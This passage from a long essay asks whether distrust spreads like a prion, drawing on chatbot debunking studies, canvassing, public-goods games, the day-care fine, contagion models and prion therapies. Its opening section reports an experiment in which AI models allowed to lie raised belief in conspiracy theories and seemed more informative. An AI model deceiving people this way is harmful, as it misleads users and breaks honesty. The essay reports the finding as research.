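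Conversations with AI have since reduced beliefs tied to people's loyalties. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,802 Republicans who believed fraud had decided the 2020 election. The conversations reduced belief more than having the AI simply tell people their claim was incorrect. Belief fell most among the firmest believers, though it also had the furthest to fall. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested such conversations on people who believed a conspiracy theory about Jews. Rand, a member of the team, reports that belief fell substantially among the 1,224 participants, and that those who had disliked Jews at the start came to view them more favourably.

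ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to a person or to an AI. This counts against the idea that a chatbot succeeds because it seems neutral to someone like Ruth, who would take a doctor for one of the plotters. *Just the facts*, a study with 1,297 participants, varied the conversations in eight ways, and most of the changes made little difference. Rabb and colleagues attribute the original effect mainly to the facts the AI presented. Hopkins and colleagues found no significant difference between arguments fitted to a person's information and arguments fitted to their values, although both versions included fact-checks.

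Conversations with AI can also lead people into false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people found the models that argued for the conspiracy more informative. Telling the models to be accurate greatly reduced how much they misled people. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief, but participants had started out undecided and had held the new belief only briefly.

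Reaching people early may help. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes conversations with Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging.

### Conversations on the doorstep

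Deep canvassers work almost the opposite way. They knock on strangers' doors, ask about their experiences without judging the answers, and tell a story of their own. The method became famous through a 2014 paper that *Science* retracted after David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped expose irregularities in its data. The two then tested the method themselves in Miami in 2015. Canvassers talked to voters for about ten minutes about transgender people and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Afterwards, these voters were less prejudiced than voters who had talked about recycling, and the difference was still there three months later.

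In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three more experiments, with 6,869 voters, on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorised immigrants. Exchanging stories changed attitudes for at least four months, while arguments alone had no detectable effect. The changes were small, around 0.08 standard deviations in one experiment.

Researchers measured different things in the chatbot and canvassing studies, which may be why facts seem to matter most in the chatbot studies and hardly at all in the canvassing ones. Canvassers tried to change how voters felt about a group of people and which policies they supported. Ruth's belief is a factual one about a vaccine, so a good story about a stranger's childhood would not refute it, though it might make her more willing to listen to the stranger.

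### How much contrary evidence does it take?

People may also resist contrary evidence for a while and then give way. David Redlawsk, Andrew Civettini and Karen Emmerson (2010) looked for such a tipping point in a simulated American primary election. About two hundred people read about invented candidates on a computer and formed a favourite. The researchers then varied the share of unwelcome information about that favourite. People who saw a small share tended to like the candidate more than before, while those who saw a large share liked the candidate less. People also became more anxious as the unwelcome information built up, and Redlawsk and his co-authors think the anxiety made them pay closer attention.

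The early rise looks like a backfire, and it deserves the same caution as other backfires from small samples. People were also rating a politician, and they can warm to a candidate under attack without believing anything false. The later fall is easier to accept, and it fits the simple model of belief traps, in which evidence seems to have no effect until it passes a threshold. But people had formed these preferences only a few minutes earlier and would lose nothing by abandoning them. The experiment can't show how much evidence Ruth would need, or whether she would keep reading long enough to get it.

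### Starting again

Nguyen doubts that an echo chamber can be taken apart one belief at a time, because a member judges each new piece of evidence by the beliefs she learned there. He imagines a teenager whose family and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. The teenager is curious, looks up outside experts and checks whether they are reliable, but judges their reliability by what the family taught. Someone who met the same evidence in a different order would have reached a different view, even though the order should make no difference to what we believe.

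Nguyen's remedy is a "social-epistemic reboot". The teenager would suspend every belief, especially those about whom to trust, and begin again by giving all sources the same tentative trust. This resembles Descartes's plan to discard all his beliefs and accept only what was certain, except that Nguyen allows people to trust others. Nguyen admits that a reboot may be psychologically impossible, and that members have no obvious reason to try it. He does not discuss the risk that someone who trusts all sources equally would give another cult as much trust as a hospital.

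His real example is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and became a star of the movement's talk radio as a teenager. At college, most students shunned Black when they learned of this background, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, began inviting Black to his Friday night dinners. He was consistently kind and slowly earned Black's trust. Black eventually left the movement, spent years exploring everything from Arabic literature to mainstream news, and became a public opponent of white nationalism.

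Nguyen concludes that people leave an echo chamber when trust between members and outsiders is repaired, and that facts from distrusted sources won't get them out. Black's story supports the part about trust, but friends also argued with Black about the evidence. In the journalist Eli Saslow's account, another student, Allison Gornik, spent many hours going through the movement's claims about race, crime and intelligence. Black came to trust one outsider first, then doubted particular claims, and rebuilt the whole belief system last. This order is closer to what probability theory predicts than a reboot at the start, since a single credible outsider can raise a person's trust in other outsiders who agree with her.

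### Evidence, trust or new surroundings?

The approach best supported by the experiments is to give people evidence that answers their own reasons for a belief. This can work within minutes, even on many people who are sure of their beliefs, and the effect can last for months. But it usually weakens a belief without ending it, and it works least well on people with the most at stake. Nobody has followed participants for years to see whether the 17-point drop in belief was a first step towards leaving.

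Trust seems to matter most where people would otherwise refuse to listen. No experiment has randomly assigned white nationalists to be befriended, so the evidence that friendship changes minds comes mainly from life stories. The befriended patients in Freeman's trial are a partial exception, since they became less convinced of their beliefs even though their therapists avoided the subject. But the trial had no group that got no extra company, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to befriending.

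The effect of new surroundings is the hardest to separate from that of the other factors. When Black went to college, new friends, new arguments, and daily life away from the movement all came at once. Many Moonies left though no one had refuted their theology. Familiar surroundings may also bring old opinions back, as with the Fox viewers. A chatbot might persuade Ruth, but she would still have lunch the next day with friends who think doctors are liars. The two-month follow-up suggests that such contact does not always undo the change, but it can't show what happens to people whose whole social life depends on the belief.

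Such people are also the least likely to appear in the studies. Costello and colleagues recruited people who answer surveys for money, and warn that their results may not apply to those who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups. For the Miami experiment, Broockman and Kalla wrote to about 68,000 voters inviting them to a survey, and ended up with 501 who came to the door. Suppose one in five people like Ruth would agree to talk to a chatbot and their belief would fall by 17 points, while the other four would ignore anything it said. The average drop would be 17 points in a study of volunteers, but 3.4 points across everyone like Ruth.

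Stories of people who leave have the same fault. We know about Derek Black because Black left and talked about it, but someone else from the same radio station may have met kind outsiders and never changed. To estimate how many people leave, researchers would have to start with a group's full membership and track everyone, including those who refuse interviews. Barker's list of members and her record of who attended the workshop come closest. But she counted who was still there after two years, and we would most like to know more about the 4% who remained.

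## Do distrust and false belief spread by contact?

Ruth's friends may have given her the belief as well as keeping her in it, and she may be passing it on to others. This claim, spread by conversion, needs separate tests for behaviour and belief, because people can pick up a friend's wariness without his opinions. Experiments show that one person's selfishness makes others less generous, though most of them stay willing to be generous again. It is harder to show that false beliefs pass from friend to friend, because friends resemble one another for other reasons too.

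### Giving if others give

Economists use public-goods games to study how selfishness spreads. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens and the group as a whole gains 0.6. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. But any player would do better by keeping all 20 and taking a share of what the others put in.

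Forty-four students in Zurich each filled in a table showing how many tokens they would give for each average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, by the other three people in their group. Any entry could determine real payments. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though usually a little less than the others' average. Another 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Most of the rest matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more.

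A single free rider can make conditional cooperators give less. Suppose three players each give the average of what the other group members gave in the previous round, while a fourth always gives nothing. If the three start by giving 8 tokens, each sees two people give 8 and one give 0, an average of 5.3, so all three give 5.3 in the next round. The middle column of the table shows how this continues.

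| Round | Each of three matchers, with one free rider | Each of four average students |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

This is much like what Sabien fears when one friend in a gift economy starts keeping accounts. But giving can decline even without a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students fill in the same kind of table, and the average response was roughly 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others gave. The last column shows four people who all follow this rule and expect the others to repeat their last contribution. None of them is purely selfish, but each gives somewhat less than the others did, so their contributions fall to about 1.7 tokens. When the students played ten real rounds, giving fell in all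 six sessions, but more slowly, by about 0.64 tokens a round, partly because people lowered their expectations of others only gradually.

### Does giving recover?

A misfolded protein keeps its new shape after the molecule that converted it has gone. If selfishness worked like that, people who had just seen giving decline should be less willing to cooperate than people who had not. Fischbacher and Gächter's design allows a test, because half the students filled in their tables before the ten rounds and half afterwards. The two sets of tables were very similar and did not differ significantly overall, although slightly more people refused to give anything under any circumstances after the rounds (18) than before them (14). Most people had stopped giving because others had stopped, and would still have given to a generous group. Ten anonymous rounds for small sums can't show what years of bad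 treatment do to someone.

Giving can also recover after a fresh start. In *Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni 1988), groups of five played ten rounds with 50 tokens each. In groups with fixed membership, average giving fell from 24 tokens to 6. Andreoni then unexpectedly told some of the players that they would play another ten rounds. The 15 people in fixed groups returned to within 0.2 tokens of what they had given in the first round, and kept giving at about their early levels. Among players whom the computer reshuffled into new groups each round, giving recovered only briefly, rising from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 and then falling to 5.3 two rounds later.

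Andreoni stopped the game after three of the extra rounds because his budget was limited, so he couldn't see how long the recovery would last. In later experiments, giving has typically jumped after a restart and then declined again. The reason people give more after a restart is also disputed. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the effect to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, which would make it poor evidence that goodwill survived, though it would still show that the low giving in round ten was not permanent.

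New rules can have a more lasting effect. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to reduce other players' earnings. Players punished free riders heavily, even though they gained nothing material from it. Groups in such experiments usually contribute much more once punishment is possible, even if their contributions have already collapsed.

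Generosity can spread in the same way as selfishness. If someone who gives 8 tokens every round replaces the free rider, the three matchers who had sunk to 1.1 tokens give 3.4 in the next round, then 4.9, and are back above 7 after five rounds. Real people are less responsive. If the three followed the average student's rule, one steady giver of 8 would raise them only to about 2.9 tokens. These games do have some tilt towards selfishness because people give a little less than they receive, but a change in the rules can outweigh it.

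### The day-care fine

Some losses of goodwill may be harder to reverse. A common worry is that people who start to treat a favour as something they pay for will go on doing so after the payment ends. The closest experimental match is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, those centres dropped the fine without explanation.

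| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (4 weeks) | During the fine (12 weeks) | After the fine (4 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. This is a large effect, but most parents still came on time. The centres had about 34 children each, so late pick-ups rose from roughly 5% of all pick-ups to 11%.

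Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations for why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. When the fine ended, they kept using the service for free. But parents may also have learned from the fine how the manager would respond to lateness. Before it, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have expelled their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and they still remembered this after it was removed. This second explanation doesn't require any loss of goodwill. Neither explanation requires parents to influence one another, since they all read the same notice. A third explanation does involve such influence,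 since a parent may feel less guilty about being late when the teacher has to stay for other children anyway.

Four weeks is also a short time for judging whether a change is permanent, and nobody tried to undo it by apologising for the fine, explaining how lateness affected the teachers, or threatening to expel children. The experiment shows only that removing a fine did not quickly restore punctuality.

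Some people also doubt the data. Econlib quotes the Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who complained that nobody had checked whether the research assistants' records were accurate and that he could not talk to the teachers. In a 2024 blog post, *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia*, Nick Brown finds it suspicious that the number of children at each centre apparently never changed in 20 weeks. A reader replied that the figure might be the number enrolled.

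Partly in answer to Rubinstein, Gneezy and Rustichini ran an 18-week follow-up at ten centres whose managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a short draft report, again found that lateness rose under the fine, and it rose further in the three weeks after the fine ended. This time they had records for each family. Lateness increased most among families who had often been late before the fine, so the fine seems to have made frequent latecomers less punctual more than it made punctual parents late.

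Fines don't always have this effect. In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had spent a year planning the fine with parents and staff, and told families about the trouble lateness caused its employees. The fine rose with income and the length of the delay, up to €10 per quarter of an hour, and the town could exclude persistent latecomers. The 2012 figure is an estimate from only 11 centres, and there was no comparison group without a fine. In those 11 centres, lateness fell by 42% between the first five months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, though it rose in three of them. If the fine caused the drop, a payment can support a norm of consideration when people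 understand it as a defence of that norm.

### One contact or several?

Beliefs may spread differently from behaviour in a game. The simplest models treat an idea like a germ that can pass from one person to another in a single contact. Researchers call this simple contagion, and it describes some rumours well. Scientific American's *How Misinformation Spreads—and Why We Trust It*, by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, gives the example of a picture of Donald Trump with an invented quotation calling Republicans the dumbest voters. A fact-checking site exposed it in October 2015, but Facebook users shared one copy more than half a million times. Each user needed to see it only once and could share it in a second.

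Refusing a vaccine for one's child is a bigger step. Some behaviours and beliefs spread only when people get confirmation from several contacts, which the sociologist Damon Centola calls complex contagion. People are likely to need that confirmation when adopting a behaviour or belief is demanding, risky or embarrassing, or when a claim is hard to believe from one person alone. Suppose Ruth is the only opponent of the vaccine among fifty friends. If a single contact gives each friend a 10% chance of adopting her view, about five will adopt it. If each friend needs to hear it from two people, Ruth will convert nobody until there is a second opponent, however often she raises the subject.

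The two kinds of contagion also spread best through different networks. A rumour spreads fast through chance acquaintances, who carry it to new places, while a belief that needs confirmation spreads better in a tight cluster, where several of a person's friends know one another and can all adopt it. Centola tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He gave 1,528 volunteers anonymous "health buddies" and told them by email when a buddy joined a health forum. In clustered networks, where buddies shared buddies, 54% of people joined, compared with 38% in networks with random links. People were more likely to join after two buddies had joined than after only one.

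Centola assigned the buddies himself, so their influence is real. But joining a forum is different from coming to believe a falsehood, and most people can join one without giving anything up. If false beliefs spread in the same way, a lone believer is much less dangerous than the prion comparison implies, and a group of several is more dangerous. The writer Blake Smith makes a similar objection to talk of "mind viruses" in *A search for meming*, arguing that adults take time to fit a new belief into what they already think.

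Ordinary contagion models also leave out evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that parents in anti-vaccine groups often work hard to find the truth, and share scientific papers as well as stories. By coincidence, some children show the first signs of autism soon after a vaccination, and a run of such cases can mislead a community that shares its evidence honestly. When O'Connor and Weatherall add conformism to their models, groups form in which people with outside contacts don't pass on what they learn because it conflicts with what the group believes, so most members never hear it. A false belief can persist in such a group without anyone actively converting anyone else.

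### What gets passed on?

Conversion also requires the new believer to end up with the same belief. Like Aunger, the French anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people rebuild ideas from cues instead of copying them, and he stresses how much they rely on what they already know.

Sperber illustrates this with a drawing that passes along a line of people, each of whom sees only the previous person's version. If the first drawing is a meaningless scribble, small errors build up and the last version looks quite different. If it is a five-pointed star, the last version will still be a star, because someone who receives a wobbly star recognises it and draws a proper one. Everybody in the line already knows what a star is, and they rely on that knowledge more than on the exact lines in front of them.

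Sperber argues that ideas tend to drift towards forms that people find easy to think of, which he calls attractors. If Ruth tells her sister a long story about an ingredient, an enzyme and a suppressed trial, her sister may remember only the claim that the vaccine contains poison. A friend who hears a different story may reach the same conclusion. Their beliefs resemble Ruth's partly because poison is a familiar idea, so the resemblance makes it look as if she passed on more than she did. Her sister might also turn the story into something milder, such as a wish to delay the vaccine until the child is older.

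Beliefs can still spread when each listener rebuilds them. The star in Sperber's example reaches the end of the line, and people who would never have thought of a conspiracy may need someone to suggest it. But rebuilding makes the listener's existing beliefs as important as the contact. The same story might alarm someone who already distrusts doctors and leave others unconcerned.

### Why friends agree

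Even if most of Ruth's friends share her view, she may not have converted them. She may have met them at a protest, or dropped friends who argued with her. Social scientists call this selection. One example is the sorting of anxious and easygoing people that Sabien describes.

Shared surroundings can also make people agree. Before the measles outbreak of 2018, an organisation in New York gave Orthodox Jewish families a 40-page anti-vaccine pamphlet. It contained a selection of alarming studies and mentioned that some vaccines contain pig gelatin. O'Connor and Weatherall also describe campaigns aimed at Somali immigrants in Minneapolis. Two neighbours in either community might hold the same belief because they had both seen the same campaign, even if they had never discussed vaccines.

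Researchers can easily mistake selection or shared surroundings for contagion. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (2008), Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher applied a standard method for detecting social contagion to American teenagers and found that height appeared to spread between friends. A friend's growth doesn't make anyone taller, so the result must have had another cause. When Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for shared surroundings, the apparent effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

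Following people over time helps, but it can't prove that distrust spreads by contact. Two people who are both becoming distrustful may become friends for that reason, and the one who gets there second will seem to have been persuaded by the first. The most reliable method is to assign contacts at random, as in Centola's work and the public-goods games. Nobody can ethically assign parents to friends who will talk them out of vaccinating, so the size of the effect of contact on beliefs like Ruth's remains unknown.

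Contact surely converts some people, since people learn most of what they believe from others. But contact alone often fails to convert, as it did with most of the people who went to the Moonies' workshop.

Trust and true beliefs can also spread through personal contact. Matthew Stevenson's dinners gave Derek Black a reason to trust one outsider and then others. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a rabbi might persuade families in Brooklyn who would ignore a health agency, because they already trust him and see him as one of their own. Complex contagion slows this spread, because one friend who vaccinates her children may not be enough to change Ruth's mind. But if two or three friends did so and told her, vaccinating would begin to look like something people like her do.

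## Where does the prion analogy mislead?

A friend can pass on trust as well as distrust, but a healthy protein cannot make a misfolded one healthy again. Beliefs differ from prions in several other ways, some of which affect how people treat believers. The table lists the similarities first, then the differences.

| | Misfolded PrP | Beliefs like Ruth's |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The shape of a chain whose amino acids stay the same | Often the interpretation of facts the person already had |
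| Feedback | Converted molecules convert others | Wary people get a wary response, which seems to justify them |
| Remedies that fail | Treatments that damage DNA or RNA | Facts from a source the person distrusts |
| How it spreads | Physical contact | A listener interprets what she hears and weighs the reasons |
| Degrees | Close to all-or-nothing for each molecule | Any level of confidence |
| Response to evidence | None | Usually some |
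| Other surroundings | Harmful in any brain | Distrust can be correct |
| Influence in reverse | Normal PrP does not repair misfolded PrP | Trustworthy people can restore trust |

### What the analogy gets right

The best part of the analogy is the idea that rearranging what a person already believes can matter as much as adding new information. Suppose Ruth's son had a fever after an earlier vaccination, and the doctor told her not to worry. For years she remembered him as a kind man calming a nervous mother, but since talking to her midwife she has remembered him as a man with something to hide. She remembers his words correctly either way, so nobody can correct her by repeating them. The analogy fits imperfectly because the midwife also told her something new, that the vaccine is harmful.

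Feedback occurs in both cases, but it does not have to grow unchecked in either. According to Caughey and colleagues, cells probably clear most new protein clumps, and disease begins when clumps grow faster than cells can remove them. In the public-goods games, giving among average students fell and then levelled off.

The point about failed remedies is sound but modest. Readers hardly need the prion analogy to see that a remedy for one problem may not work on another.

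People who use the analogy tend to overlook that prions and beliefs are also alike in often failing to convert what they contact. A prion from one species may fail to convert the slightly different protein of another. Chronic wasting disease, a prion disease of deer and elk, has spread widely in North America, yet Caughey and colleagues know of no human case. Mad cow disease did cross to humans and caused more than 200 cases. Whether Ruth's story about the vaccine convinces people likewise depends on who hears it.

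### Is the believer a molecule or a patient?

The analogy inconsistently compares a person to both a molecule and a patient. Writers treat a person as a molecule that changes shape when it touches another when describing how distrust spreads, but as a patient with a diseased brain when calling the condition incurable. A patient's brain contains vast numbers of PrP molecules, and what is true of one molecule need not be true of the patient.

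Prion disease is irreversible largely because it kills neurons, and beliefs have no equivalent effect. Zhu, Bradford and Mabbott (2026) explain in *Therapeutic strategies in prion disease* that patients have usually lost many neurons before doctors make the diagnosis. Ruth's belief does not destroy the abilities she would need to change her mind. She can still compare sources and notice contradictions, as she presumably does when she buys a car. The nearest human counterpart to dead neurons is what people give up for a belief. Charles Laughead lost his job over the flying saucers, and members of a closed group may lose their old friends. Such losses can make a belief harder to abandon and can outlast it.

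People can also accept or reconsider a belief for reasons, whereas a molecule has no reasons for joining a fibre. Ruth's sister can ask how the midwife knows and decide that the answer isn't good enough. If a study convinces her and later turns out to be a fraud, she has grounds to reconsider, even though belief perseverance may slow her down.

In a related point, Blake Smith notes that most people who see a picture on social media do nothing, while others pass it on, add a comment, or make a new version. He adds that advertisers would pay a fortune for an idea that everyone had to spread, and takes their failure to find one as a hint that ideas are not viruses. This is weak evidence, because real viruses also fail to infect many of the people they reach. His description of what people do is more persuasive, because people who rewrite a message before sending it on change it deliberately,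 which infected cells don't do.

The infection analogy also makes partial change easy to miss. If a conversation leaves Ruth less sure that the vaccine is harmful but still inclined to believe it, an observer who sorts people into infected and healthy will count the conversation as a failure. Yet Ruth might now be willing to ask a doctor about the next vaccine.

The analogy misleads most seriously when distrust is correct. Suppose two women in different countries each say that their health ministry hides vaccine injuries, and only one is right. They are equally confident, distrust the same kinds of people and give critics the same answers. A pathologist can find misfolded PrP by examining only a patient's brain tissue, but nobody could tell which woman is mistaken without investigating the ministries.

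### Prions that are curable, useful or harmless

The analogy also makes prions sound harder to eliminate than they are. Yeast cells have their own prions, made from different proteins, and biologists can cure the cells of them. One of these prions, [PSI+], depends on a protein called Hsp104, which cuts its fibres into pieces small enough for a dividing cell to pass to its daughter cells. Caughey and colleagues report that either too little or too much Hsp104 rids yeast of [PSI+]. Even the normal level eliminates some variants of the prion.

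A self-copying protein shape does not always cause disease, and prions have useful roles beyond memory. The fungus *Podospora anserina* uses a prion to reject fusion with genetically different neighbours. Tau, a protein that forms tangles in Alzheimer's disease, can also form assemblies able to start further clumping as part of normal physiology or a response to stress. Caughey and colleagues think cells may normally clear these assemblies away.

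People also differ in their resistance. Kuru spread among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea through funeral feasts at which they ate dead relatives. In 2009 Simon Mead, John Collinge and colleagues reported a variant of the PrP gene in people from the area where kuru had been most common. The variant changes a single amino acid, and nobody in their sample who had kuru carried it. In later experiments, mice that made only the variant protein resisted every prion strain the researchers gave them.

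Having no PrP gives the same protection, so mice without the gene cannot get prion disease. About one person in 18,000 has only one working copy of the gene and appears healthy. This led researchers to ask whether removing the protein would help an animal already infected. Mallucci, Dickinson and colleagues (2003), in *Depleting neuronal PrP in prion infection prevents disease and reverses spongiosis*, tested this in mice with an established brain infection. They had engineered the mice to make PrP only for about the first nine weeks of life (Seppa, *Early Fix*).

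The mice's brains had begun to develop the small holes typical of prion disease. After the neurons stopped making PrP, this damage reversed, the neurons survived, and the mice did not become ill, even though misfolded protein still built up outside the neurons. In *A Potential Prion Therapy Focuses Attention on Protein Conversion*, Heimer quotes the researchers' conclusion that the misfolded protein is probably not directly toxic, and that the harm seems to come from conversion inside neurons. In a later study, *Targeting cellular prion protein reverses early cognitive deficits and neurophysiological dysfunction*, Mallucci, White and colleagues found that infected mice also recovered from early problems with memory and behaviour.

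Neither these results nor deaths from Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease can show whether Ruth will recover. Prion biology is varied enough to illustrate almost any view of belief. It even offers a loose counterpart to the backfire effect. When cells break up large clumps of misfolded PrP, they can leave small ones, which are the most infectious for their weight and so may help the prion spread. Someone could use this as a metaphor to argue that corrections make matters worse, even though corrections usually work.

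### Is there a cure for people?

Doctors have no cure for prion disease in humans, and no treatment has been shown to slow it. In autumn 2026 Case Western Reserve University's *Ongoing Clinical Research Studies for Prion Disease* still described it as "an invariably fatal condition without treatment or cure". Half of patients die within a year of their first symptoms.

Most of the older drugs came from other branches of medicine. Quinacrine, once a malaria drug, reliably stopped misfolded PrP from accumulating in infected cells, but it failed in animals and in patients. The antibiotic doxycycline helped some animals but failed in a trial on people with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Zhu and colleagues suggest that doctors gave doxycycline too late and that too little may have reached the brain.

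Newer drugs aim to reduce the supply of normal PrP, as Mallucci's experiments did. ION717, the first to reach patients, is a short strand of genetic material that interferes with production of the protein. *ION717 trial re-opens with 3rd dosing regimen* (2026) reports that its maker, Ionis Pharmaceuticals, enrolled 56 patients in 2024 and added a third dosing regimen in March 2026. Ionis said the early safety data were encouraging but could not establish whether the drug works. It expected the last patient visit in February 2027.

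A second drug, a small interfering RNA, entered its first human trial in April 2026. *Divalent siRNA for prion disease* (Gentile, Corridon and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier tests of the approach in mice. A single dose given to mice after symptoms began lowered PrP by 49% and increased survival time by 64%, according to the Broad Institute's *Clinical trial of a prion disease drug candidate begins enrolling participants*. In the human trial, fifteen patients will each get one dose, and another fifteen people will get none, for comparison. The trial has since opened to people who carry a harmful mutation but have no symptoms.

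*Divalent siRNA clinical trial is now recruiting* (2026) cautions that lowering PrP in mice slowed the disease but did not halt it or reverse existing symptoms. This is less hopeful than Mallucci's result but compatible with it, because Mallucci's mice stopped making PrP in their neurons early and completely, whereas the drug roughly halves the protein in animals that are already ill.

Gene editing might require only one treatment. An, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *In vivo base editing extends lifespan of a humanized mouse model*, used viruses to carry an editor into the brains of mice with the human PrP gene. The editor writes an early stop signal into the gene, so the cell makes only a harmless fragment. It halved the amount of PrP, and 13 treated mice lived 52% longer after infection than 11 controls. However, the researchers treated the mice a week before infecting them, so the experiment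 tested prevention. The dose of virus was also toxic, and eight mice across the two groups became so ill that the researchers excluded them before the infection. A later version of the editor lowered PrP by 63% with less than a sixth of the dose.

The comparison with an incurable disease is accurate for patients in 2026, but medical advances could change that. The treatments are poor models for dealing with beliefs. The leading drugs reduce the amount of healthy protein available for conversion, and the equivalent in Ruth's town would be to reduce the number of people who trust doctors.

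### The quarrel over "mind viruses"

Writers compared ideas to diseases long before anyone knew about prions. Boudry's article in Quillette traces the comparison to Gabriel Tarde and Gustave Le Bon, French writers of the late nineteenth century who thought that ideas and behaviour spread like infections. The biologist Richard Dawkins made it famous. According to Smith, he was calling religion a virus in newspapers in 1990. His "Viruses of the Mind", a 1991 lecture published in 1993, developed the idea by comparing religion to biological and computer viruses. The essay lists symptoms by which believers might recognise their infection, such as seeing strong faith without evidence as a virtue.

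Dawkins denied that science is a virus too, although it also passes from mind to mind. He argued that scientific ideas spread because they survive tests and have evidence behind them. Smith objects that this distinguishes ideas by their merits, not by how people acquire them. Dawkins has a partial answer, because a community that tests its ideas does select them differently from one that forbids doubt. But most people who accept the theory of evolution have not tested it themselves and believed a teacher, as others believed a priest. To decide which of them has the virus, one must first find out which belief has good evidence behind it, and calling the other belief a virus then adds nothing.

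Boudry defends the comparison on different grounds. He thinks the most useful meaning of "mind virus" is Darwinian, and that some beliefs have evolved, largely through blind selection, in ways that help them spread. Suppose one midwife tells mothers that a vaccine is harmful, and another adds that doctors will deny it. If mothers are more likely to still believe the second version after seeing a doctor, it will become more common, though neither midwife planned this.

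Researchers could test this hypothesis by following rival versions of a story to see which last. It would explain why popular conspiracy theories so often come with reasons to distrust critics. But it concerns which ideas become common, not what happens in a believer's mind. Each mother may have thought carefully about what she heard, and any of them may change her mind later. True warnings, such as those honest doctors give patients about quacks, evolve in the same way.

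Boudry also reports that some academics object to disease metaphors. They say the metaphors at best restate the familiar fact that ideas pass between people, and at worst portray believers as helpless dupes, demonise them and feed social panics. The first objection is too strong if it covers the mathematics of contagion, which can predict how quickly a rumour will travel through a network. But calling a belief a disease also implies that it is harmful, and the mathematics doesn't support that, because the same equations describe the spread of jokes and recipes.

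Boudry accepts that people call beliefs diseases to attack their opponents. During the 2016 American election, each side accused the other of a psychiatric condition, "Trump Derangement Syndrome" or "Clinton Derangement Syndrome". Boudry thinks Elon Musk's vow to destroy the "woke mind virus" is arguably another example. Such insults let people dismiss a view without arguing against it. This abuse doesn't show that the concept is wrong, as Boudry would presumably reply, but it does mean that anyone who uses the concept should be able to say what the believers got wrong.

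### Can the label seal itself?

Calling a belief a prion can protect the accuser from criticism, much as a conspiracy theory protects its believers. Suppose a neighbour decides that Ruth has caught distrust like a disease. He can then dismiss her reasons by saying that infected people always produce them, call her anger a symptom, and say that a friend who defends her has caught it too. Popper said that Marxists and psychoanalysts explained away their critics in the same way.

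If Ruth denies being infected, the neighbour learns nothing from her denial, because nearly everyone would deny it, whether or not they were infected. If he treats the denial as another symptom, he makes Mitchell's mistake and counts his own suspicion as evidence.

Anyone can also apply the label to beliefs they reject. Ruth can truthfully say that her doctor caught his trust in vaccines at medical school, passes it on to patients, and has an answer to every objection. The difference between their beliefs lies in the evidence about the vaccine, which neither can settle by diagnosing the other. Boudry opens his article by asking, "if you were infected by one, how could you tell?" You would have to check the belief as you would any other.

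Researchers can test general claims about people that are based on the analogy, such as the claim that corrections usually strengthen false beliefs, and find them wrong. But the analogy becomes self-sealing when someone uses it to avoid listening to a particular person. A fair test is to ask the neighbour what he would expect to hear from someone who disagreed with him for good reasons. If he cannot describe anything different from what Ruth says, he has no basis for his diagnosis.

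The analogy also carries a practical risk. If Ruth's friends have told her that the authorities treat doubters as sick, a health official who calls her beliefs a brain disease proves them right on that point. Nguyen's imaginary cult leader relied on outsiders to prove him right in the same way.

### Quarantine and its alternatives

Isolation and destruction make sense for real prions. Caughey and colleagues describe a barn that had housed sheep with scrapie. People tried four times to decontaminate it with bleach, but healthy sheep that later moved in still became infected. Keeping sheep out of a barn does little harm.

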